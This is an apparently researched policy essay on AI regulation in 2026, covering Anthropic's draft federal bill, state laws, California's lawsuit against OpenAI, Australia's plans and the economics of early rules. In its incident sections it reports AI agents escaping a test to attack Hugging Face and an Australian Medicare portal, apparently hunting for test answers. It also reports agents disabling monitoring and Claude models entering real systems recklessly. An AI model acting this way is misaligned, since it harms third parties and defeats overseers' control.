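Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects most of Cimino's reply. He thinks the comparison with workplaces fails because some AI accidents might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also objects that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He adds that a draft a company gives to legislators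 becomes a starting point for bargaining, so a weak draft can weaken the law Congress eventually passes.

Critics disagreed more about the motive than about the text. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests first, while Hashim thinks the company wanted to protect itself after the Trump administration had targeted it. Hashim's explanation doesn't require bad faith. A company that fears an arbitrary official has good reason to want a judge involved, and that fear was reasonable after the president dismissed a nuclear regulator in 2025. But involving a judge also limits officials who act carefully.

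The draft fits the definition of early acceptance because it would bind every leading developer and require the outside evaluation that SB 53 lacks. It would also stop states from setting stricter rules. Because Anthropic supported both a safety rule and federal preemption in the same document, its critics and its defenders could both describe the draft accurately.

### Anthropic's position in December 2026

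On 30 November, Amodei published an essay that proposed five principles for legislation and warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. By then, Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry 2026), published in the conservative *National Review*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

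A week later Amodei answered a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong rules. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports that he promised to support internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors, and power to delay or block a release on safety grounds. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He admitted that the company should not have presented the October draft as a complete bill and that the draft's preemption clause was too broad. He defended Anthropic's record on SB 1047 and SB 53 as an attempt to get the strictest rules that could pass.

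A federal minimum would leave the California, New York and Illinois laws in force, so it would lack preemption, the one thing Cruz has said a federal law must include. Democratic control of Congress makes his support less important, but Trump can still veto a bill, and Senate Republicans can still block most legislation. Anthropic may again have to choose between a national rule that preempts state laws and no national rule. Its October draft remains the best evidence of the bargain it was prepared to offer, because it contains the terms the company gave legislators.

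## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring a regulatory backlash?

The AI incidents of summer 2026 led to a lawsuit from California, plans for new laws in Australia and a rush of bills in Congress. By early December, neither Congress nor the Australian parliament had passed a law in response. OpenAI, the company most at fault, faced most of the legal trouble, and there is little sign that other developers lost customers or investors.

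These events only partly test the idea that incidents bring harsher rules, because AI developers had already made voluntary promises and come under a modest state law, and the incidents fell well short of a disaster.

### The intrusions

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that uses an AI model to do tasks with little human direction, got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. In July about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and meant to keep them off the internet. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test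 answers and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and other companies then disclosed intrusions by their own models. Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Nobody reported any injuries.

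### Three weeks in September

Congress became interested in September, after several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators' draft would have legally required developers to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

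Other legislators revived older ideas. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in 2025 to create a federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems. In mid-September they pressed for a vote on it, writing that the agents' attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Representative Ted Lieu campaigned for his existing bill requiring companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems. Senator John Kennedy also planned a kill-switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence.

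On 16 September, twenty organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for enforceable standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. These demands went much further than the voluntary testing and published safety plans that companies had accepted before the summer.

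By then Congress had little chance of passing a law quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". On 29 September they reported, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections. The same day, the leading developers signed their voluntary accord with Trump, and a Republican senator blocked Mark Warner's bill.

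The September rush partly fits Kahn's argument that campaigners ask for more after a disaster and put moderates off. But the president's opposition, the election calendar and the dispute over state laws would have made even a mild bill hard to pass. It is also unclear how much of the rush the incidents caused. Hawley and Blumenthal cited them directly, but Solender dates the new bipartisan efforts from the employees' warnings, which came seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

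### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in early September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His complaint relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Neither law is specific to AI.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.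 Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas mostly with material it had already published.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

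The possible fine depends on how a court counts violations. The state can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But in 2020 a California judge used this law and a related one on advertising to fine Johnson & Johnson $344 million (later cut to $302 million on appeal) over its marketing of surgical mesh. The fine was that large because the judge counted individual misleading communications. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, so a court might count individual communications in this case too.

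The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order to stop them. The order could matter more than the fine, because it could set strict conditions on how OpenAI tests its models. Those conditions would not bind its competitors.

### Did existing rules or disclosure help anyone?

SB 53, the state law on catastrophic AI risks, had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the complaint's caption does not cite it. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack that injured nobody could easily fall outside both duties. The unfair-practices law lets the state rely on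 breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter in court.

OpenAI had also signed a binding agreement before Bonta allowed it to restructure in 2025, with security commitments that included an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement did not prevent a lawsuit against OpenAI, and may have made one more likely by giving Bonta a continuing interest in the company's security before anything went wrong.

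Voluntary disclosure did not protect OpenAI either. Bonta used the company's publications against it, including its reports that internal agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies might conclude that they should publish less, but Bonta also accused OpenAI of disclosing too little, and the gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 is one of the most damaging facts in his case. Publishing all of them would have given him more incidents to cite but less reason to call the company misleading.

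California did not sue Anthropic, Meta or Google over the intrusions they disclosed. Their openness may have helped, but their incidents also seem to have been smaller than the attack by 700 agents. Four companies with incidents of different sizes are too few to show how much disclosure mattered. California may still sue the three, because Bonta has said he is watching whether the wider industry obeys state law.

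### Australia's plans

Australia came closer than the United States to adopting new rules in response to an incident. In October, Jason Kwon of OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach to a parliamentary committee on AI, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Anthropic had to appear at the same hearing, although it was not involved in the breach.

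On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He called the direct effects of OpenAI's Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which also reported plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented compulsory reporting of AI breaches as settled policy. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check how far the breach justified the plans.

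The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company commits that offence if an employee or agent pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to stop them. If the government wrote an AI offence in the same way, only a developer that had taken good precautions could defend itself after an incident. The government has not said whether it will do so.

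Even in Australia, the breach was not the only cause. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the government was already toughening its approach to AI before it learned of the breach, and that new laws could start in 2027.

| Response | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026, before the incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
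| Illinois's audit law | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal bills on evaluation, kill switches and blocking unsafe models | Not passed |
| The companies' accord with President Trump | Signed, but not legally binding |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed, with no judgment |
| Australia's reporting duty and AI regulator | Planned |

The governor of Illinois signed the state's law in the month of the Hugging Face attack, but legislators had probably settled the text before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its session at the end of May.

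### What voters thought

American voters were hostile to AI companies by the autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 91 per cent of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

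Much of this hostility predated the incidents. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in its March poll. The incidents may have changed opinion on narrower questions, but a single poll taken afterwards can't show whether they did. Even after the summer's incidents with runaway agents, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about agents acting on their own.

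Many voters also feared for their jobs, and local opponents of data centres objected to their effects on electricity bills, water and noise. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future, the largest network, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

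Most of the Republicans that either side of the AI industry backed lost their races. Those losses are weak evidence of voters' views on AI regulation, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and Republicans lost many races where AI hardly came up. The most direct contest over safety rules, the June primary for a New York House seat, took place before the Hugging Face attack. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and the Anthropic-backed Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

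After the elections some legislators asked for more than they had in September. Sanders and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told the magazine it was uncertain whether the government could legally impose a pause on the whole industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would accept a verifiable pause if it was global and included China, which he thought unlikely.

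Slotkin also wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee is an imperfect model because it became one of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can build support for a bill but has no formal power to advance one.

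### Did other developers pay for OpenAI's mistakes?

Nobody seems to have published an event study of the 2026 incidents, and one would be hard to do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares that summer. Google's parent company and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from advertising, and both had intrusions of their own to disclose. A fall in their share prices could therefore reflect their own mistakes as easily as OpenAI's.

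OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which included the Hugging Face attack. That was almost three times as much as a year earlier (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, 2026). By the end of November its revenue was reportedly running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months before (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

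Customers evidently did not desert OpenAI in the weeks after the attack. Growth may have stalled later, after the news from Australia and the employees' warnings, but competitors also released strong new models that autumn. If customers left because of the incidents, some probably went to those competitors, which would have gained from OpenAI's trouble as Airbus did from the grounding of the 737 MAX.

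Anthropic also went ahead with its plans to sell shares to the public. It filed an amended prospectus with American securities regulators on 10 November, nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack became public. The filing shows that the company still expected to find buyers, but it doesn't show whether they would have paid more without the incidents.

OpenAI's political troubles spread to other developers more clearly than any commercial ones did. Anthropic had to answer questions in the Australian parliament, and any law Australia passes will probably bind every developer. The draft Senate bill would have let the government block any company's models. The votes against data centres also affected the whole industry, though they had little to do with runaway agents.

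### Why 2026 is a weak test

It is too early to say that Congress will not act. By early December, about four and a half months had passed since OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. Congress took about eight months to pass a drug law after the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, a year to pass the toy law after the recalls of 2007, and 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The Congress that convenes in January will have new leaders in both houses. O'Connor thinks AI companies should expect some safety legislation and prepare for it now. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubts that Congress will "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies help write the laws and pay for campaigns.

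The response also looks milder than it might have been because there was no federal AI regulator. After the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, the Interior Department was able to halt deepwater drilling within about five weeks because it already controlled the permits. No federal agency had comparable power over the training or testing of AI models, so the federal government could do little quickly except negotiate with the companies. Bonta turned to consumer law partly for the same reason.

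California's lawsuit is about the incidents, but states had also begun suing OpenAI before its agents attacked anyone. Florida's attorney general sued on 1 June, alleging that the company had hidden the dangers of ChatGPT from the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-November at least eight states were suing over harm from the chatbot.

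Most importantly, the incidents may not have been severe enough to test the claim. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) treat the July attack as a warning and think AI development is still in its "pre-disaster period". They compare this period with the years before the *Challenger* space shuttle accident, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, when engineers or managers saw warning signs and grew used to them. They concede that these three cases, chosen because disaster followed, cannot show how often such warnings lead to disaster.

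If the comparison is right, the July attack on Hugging Face is more like the stuck valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which changed almost nothing, than the accident at Three Mile Island, which changed the rules for every plant. A mild response to the attack is therefore poor evidence that the response to a deadly AI accident would also be mild.

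## Would AI developers do better under modest rules adopted early?

The incidents of 2026 were too mild to show whether early rules soften a backlash, so the case for such rules still rests on argument and comparisons with other industries. AI developers would probably gain from modest rules, mainly because the rules would burden them so little. Whether the rules would protect them is much less certain. Anthropic had supported binding rules more than any of its competitors, but in June 2026 a sudden federal order led it to withdraw its newest models worldwide for more than two weeks.

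A cheap rule that quiets demands for a stricter one benefits developers even if it prevents no accidents, but the public benefits only if the rule makes harm less likely.

### The case for acting early

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm. Among its evidence of urgency was that AI models had gone from solving about 2 per cent of the real programming problems in one test to 49 per cent in a year.

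Anthropic wanted developers to publish their safety policies and test results, with some way of checking that both were accurate. It also wanted the law to be simple, because burdensome rules could turn people against necessary ones. Anthropic already had a safety policy that required stricter safeguards as a model's dangerous abilities grew, so a law would have added little to its obligations and would have bound its competitors too. It also said that better security would protect developers' secrets from thieves, and that its own safety research had unexpectedly helped the rest of its work.

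Anthropic gave no evidence that laws written after an accident are worse than other laws, and the record of other industries is mixed. The 2008 toy safety law burdened small firms that had recalled nothing, but large drug companies prospered under the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. A better reason to act early is to have a working rule ready, because officials may copy it in a crisis, as they did with the oil industry's own standard in 2010.

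Salib, the law professor who criticised opponents of state AI bills, argues that mistakes in an early state law would be easy enough to correct. He says the first such law cannot create a patchwork, because there is no other law for it to conflict with. Other states may copy it, and if conflicting laws do multiply, Congress can override them. Banning state laws in advance risks years without any rule, and he called four years "an eternity" in AI. Drawing on history, the Institute for Law and AI similarly recommends in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that Congress override narrow categories of state law over several years, in response to what states do.

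The states have mostly behaved as Salib hoped. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and only Illinois has added a substantial new duty, the annual audit. But his remedy for bad state laws is for Congress to override them. He did not expect Congress to pass a safety law soon, and if it is too divided to do that, it may also be too divided to override a state's law.

Insurance could partly substitute for regulation. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks but says it did not pay for his research, argues that frontier developers spend too little on safety because safety research is expensive, competitors can use many of its findings, and developers are racing for market share. He adds that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of the loss.

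Trout would require the largest developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they owned together. A developer could not use its own subsidiary as the insurer, since nobody outside the company would then be checking it. He expects that the shared insurer would not appear without a mandate.

A mandate of this kind could raise developers' profits, even after they paid the premiums. Setting aside the money that comes back to them as claims, they gain if

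yearly cost of the checks and of running the insurer < fall in the yearly chance of an accident × each developer's loss from one

Free riding would discourage a single developer from buying such cover for this reason, and a mandate removes that problem. But nobody can yet estimate the right-hand side confidently, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Trout looks to how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Developers who own their insurer may also prefer one that asks few questions. The nuclear utilities' mutual insurer had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an AI insurer would probably need a regulator too.

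### The case for waiting

The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 as premature. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that legislators should wait for clearer evidence of catastrophic risks. He thought this evidence would help them write a more precise law and would probably prompt action by the federal government, which he considered better suited to the job than California.

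Ball argued that waiting would be a mistake only if models jumped from nearly harmless to catastrophic, their developers or users were out of control, and governments stayed indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happened. He found the sudden jump the most believable of the three, because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. He thought the loss of control unlikely, since companies can monitor how customers use their models and shut down abuse. He did not believe governments would stay indifferent, because the federal government had taken radical control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic and could seize an AI laboratory's computers under the Defense Production Act.

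This argument shows that waiting will probably turn out all right, but that isn't enough reason to reject a modest precaution. If the three conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all three would hold one time in eight, which is a high risk if the result is a catastrophe. They are probably not independent, because a sudden jump leaves developers less time to build safeguards and governments less time to notice. Ball's case is much stronger against a burdensome rule, and he was writing about SB 1047, which had heavy penalties and compulsory audits.

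His confidence in developers' control also weakened in the summer of 2026. He had considered customers misusing a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own tests. Evidence of danger also does not always lead to action. Kroll, Smart and colleagues point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that people knew about the hazards behind Bhopal, Three Mile Island and the *Challenger* accident beforehand and did not act on them.

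Ball gave another reason for caution in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that "regulation invites path dependency". His example was open-source AI, which might one day limit the power of the largest AI companies. An early rule that discouraged it could close off that possibility before anyone understood its value.

Ball has never opposed all rules. On a Lawfare podcast about SB 1047, he called transparency about safety plans a good idea for the industry. In February 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he still opposed detailed safety standards because he doubted that officials could write good ones. But he saw the freedom that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave to companies as partly a strength, and said the more serious defect was that nobody checked whether companies followed their own plans. He wanted private experts to do the checking under federal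 oversight. Ball had interests in the question. He held a small stake in the company where Trout works, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on policy.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked for disclosure first. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to make outside testing compulsory and to let the government block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aeroplane.

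Under this plan, the modest rule is a step toward a strict one. If legislators follow Amodei's advice, a developer that accepts disclosure in the hope of avoiding further rules would probably face them anyway.

Premature rules could also provoke a reaction that makes later rules weaker. If legislators act on a danger that does not appear for years, voters may remember the cost and the false alarm, and opponents will be better organised when the danger does appear. The reaction to SB 1047 gives this worry some support. Within a year of the bill's passage, the House had voted to block most state AI laws and investors were funding a campaign against them. But the Senate rejected the ban, and the reaction did not stop California from passing a milder law, SB 53, a year after SB 1047 was vetoed.

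SB 1047 never took effect, so it cannot show how people respond to a premature law once they have to obey it. The toy law provides some evidence, since it was far too heavy for small makers, yet Congress relaxed those parts and kept the rest. A light rule gives opponents less to complain about, so the worry about backlash is mainly a reason to keep early rules light.

### The federal order of June 2026

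In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. The White House then asked the company not to expand access. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials had no specific legal authority to block a model and no set threshold for doing so. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

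In June Anthropic released Fable, a commercial version of Mythos with strict safeguards. A few days later officials learned that someone had bypassed some of the safeguards, and they demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. When it did not, the government used export controls to bar everyone who was not a US person from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Ball said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that the government had given about 90 minutes' notice. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, no single body of law squarely supported the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in Willison (2026).

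Ball was right that the government would act quickly, but he did not like the result. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) compares the episode to a country with no drug regulator that suddenly bans a useful drug over its side effects. In his view, such a country moves within weeks from an "implausibly laissez-faire" system to an "incomprehensibly strict" one. He had expected Congress to write a careful law once there was evidence, but it passed nothing.

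Anthropic had been right to fear hasty rules, but the order did not follow a disaster, and the company's support for early regulation did not protect it. SB 53, which was already in force, requires developers to publish information and report incidents. It gives nobody the power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so officials had no procedure under it to follow instead of issuing the order.

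Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the outcome as the worst kind of licensing system, arbitrary and imposed after release. A Just Security article, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, argues that such swings show the country needs a more stable system. A federal law with defined tests and a right of appeal would probably have helped Anthropic, though perhaps not much. Ball saw political motives in the order as well as real concern about security, and officials who were willing to stretch export law might have stretched a safety law too. A developer that wants protection from arbitrary officials therefore needs a rule that specifies what officials should test and when they may act, which is much more demanding than a duty to publish a safety plan.

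### Can a weak rule be worse than none?

Some critics oppose modest rules because they want much stricter ones. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argue that a weak federal law could do as much harm as no law. All three work at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. They feared a law that would require some disclosure, stop states from going further and make the industry look responsible. They think disclosure is necessary, but they also want bans on the worst uses of AI and tests before companies deploy it.

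Facial recognition is a precedent for AI developers. In 2019, as demands grew to ban police from using it, several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. With Microsoft's support, Washington state then passed a law that provided for optional audits and public consultation instead of a ban.

Much of the damage they describe comes from the ban on stronger state laws. SB 53 imposes weaker duties than its supporters first wanted, but it did not stop Illinois from requiring audits less than a year later. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden both laws, so the objection applies much more strongly to it. A modest rule may cost a developer the same to obey whether or not it blocks stronger state laws, but a rule that blocks them is worth more to the developer and less to the public.

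The objection that a weak law makes the industry look responsible is harder to answer. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, weak promises reduced support for strict laws if every firm made them. A weak law would cover every large firm, so it might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this. It might instead increase support for strict laws. Psychologists have studied whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one, but a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. Those experiments concerned individuals, so they are little help in predicting how legislators would act.

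Disclosure rules, unlike other modest rules, produce evidence. Ball wanted legislators to wait for proof of danger, but the companies hold much of that proof. A law that makes developers publish test results and protects employees who report problems could bring it out sooner. That should appeal both to people who want strict rules and to people who want evidence first.

Disclosure works only if the law defines what companies must disclose. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Its drafters wrote this definition with finished products in mind and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, at most the category of serious harm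 to property could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face. If a serious warning falls outside the definition, developers save some paperwork, but the public may never hear about it.

### How AI compares with earlier industries

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, compared with about 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's chemical data. With so few companies, it is easier to agree on a rule and harder for any of them to break it unnoticed. Each large developer would also bear a large share of an industry-wide loss, which gives it more reason to pay for prevention. The nuclear utilities were a small group too, but most did not compete for customers. Because AI developers do compete, a club like the utilities' institute would be harder to run, and they have more reason to want a law that binds everyone at once.

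Developers' reputations are probably less closely linked than those of chemical makers were in the late 1980s. Customers know whose model they are using, much as airlines knew that Boeing had made the 737 MAX. The June 2026 order covered only Anthropic's models, and the company's competitors could keep selling theirs. Each developer therefore has less commercial reason to worry about the others' safety. That could change after an accident bad enough for people to blame AI in general, which is Trout's concern.

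Modest rules would cost developers little. Ball estimated that financial auditors' fees average less than 0.10 per cent of a listed company's revenue, though the estimate is rough because he had an AI system analyse company filings to get it. At that rate, a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for full duties under SB 53, would pay at most $500,000 a year, and OpenAI, with about $50 billion, at most $50 million. An AI audit could cost several times as much as a financial one, because auditors would need scarce experts and access to secret systems. Even ten times as much would be at most 1 per cent of revenue.

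Critics complained in 2023 that AI regulation would benefit only the biggest companies, as Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported. An audit with a high fixed cost could have that effect, as the toy tests did. The California and New York laws avoid most of this problem by applying their main duties only to large developers.

Delaying a release could cost developers much more than an audit would. Suppose a new model would add $5 billion a year to the sales of a company with $50 billion in revenue. Each month of waiting for approval would cost it about $400 million in sales, eight times the audit fee. By this measure, requiring developers to publish a plan is modest, but requiring a long test before release is not, unless evaluators can do most of the work while the company is still finishing the model. The public may still gain from the delay, since testing after release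 finds a dangerous fault only when people are already using the model.

Outside verification is much weaker in AI than in the industries that gained most from early rules. Brundage and colleagues find that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They define four levels of assurance for AI audits, the first of which matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The meat packers could show German importers that a government inspector had examined the animal, but AI developers have nothing as convincing to offer a sceptical customer.

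This harms careful developers as well as the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. Within a day an advocacy group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking the law by not following its own safety policy. Ball, who was advising an organisation writing a report on the law, declined to say who was right. He said that no trusted body could settle the matter, so people argued about it online. Even if OpenAI had complied, it had no good way to prove it.

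Open-weight and foreign developers create a problem that meat packers and early airlines did not face. The Montreal Protocol put pressure on foreign makers of refrigerants by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it, but a model that a foreign company gives away can spread over the internet without passing through customs. Anthropic argued in 2024 that rules should depend on measured risk, whether or not a developer publishes its model's weights. That is fair to American companies, but it does not reach developers abroad. Ball thinks open models will lag behind the best closed ones for a while, which would give governments time to prepare.

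American developers could obey every early rule and still suffer from someone else's accident, as utilities in other countries did after Chernobyl. A rule would help them only if voters and officials could tell regulated models from unregulated ones. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from every customer, but a company that has released a model's weights cannot recall them.

The last large difference is how fast AI changes. The eighteen months in which Anthropic had urged governments to act ended in spring 2026. By then California had a law in force and New York had passed one, but Congress had not. Amodei thinks policy is at least a year behind the technology. A law that names a particular test may be out of date before it takes effect. A law that lets companies choose their own tests lasts longer, but they can choose easy ones. An agency that can update its standards avoids both problems. Developers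 have less to fear from changing standards than nuclear utilities did, because a model takes months to build and a reactor took a decade. A company can usually meet a new standard with its next model.

### Harm larger than the company

Most arguments about backlash assume that an industry survives to face it and can pay for what it has done. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own losses understate the harm from a very large accident. In simplified form:

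company's yearly gain from a rule = d × (the smaller of H and W) − C

public's yearly gain = d × H − C

Here d is the fall in the yearly chance of an accident, H is the harm the accident would do, W is the company's worth and C is the yearly cost of the rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company is worth $1 trillion and the accident would do $10 trillion of harm. The rule costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. Each year, the company spends $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so it ends up $1 billion worse off. The public avoids $10 billion of expected harm, so it ends up $8 billion better off after subtracting the cost of the rule.

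Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Trout lists this among the problems that insurance can reduce, because an insurer with more at stake may insist on precautions the company would skip. But insurance helps only up to the policy limit, and in the 1950s private insurers would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a severe nuclear accident.

Fear of a backlash gives developers no reason to prevent the most extreme accidents, because if an AI system killed most of the people on Earth, no legislature would be left to punish the industry. Executives would have other reasons to prevent such an accident, including their own survival. Amodei accepts that AI may one day threaten humanity and that governments would then need more aggressive measures than those he proposes now, but he would wait to design them until that danger begins to emerge. This works if there is a warning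 first, as there was with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. Without a warning, governments would have to adopt the stricter rules before they had evidence of the danger, when it would be hardest to persuade developers that accepting them was good business.
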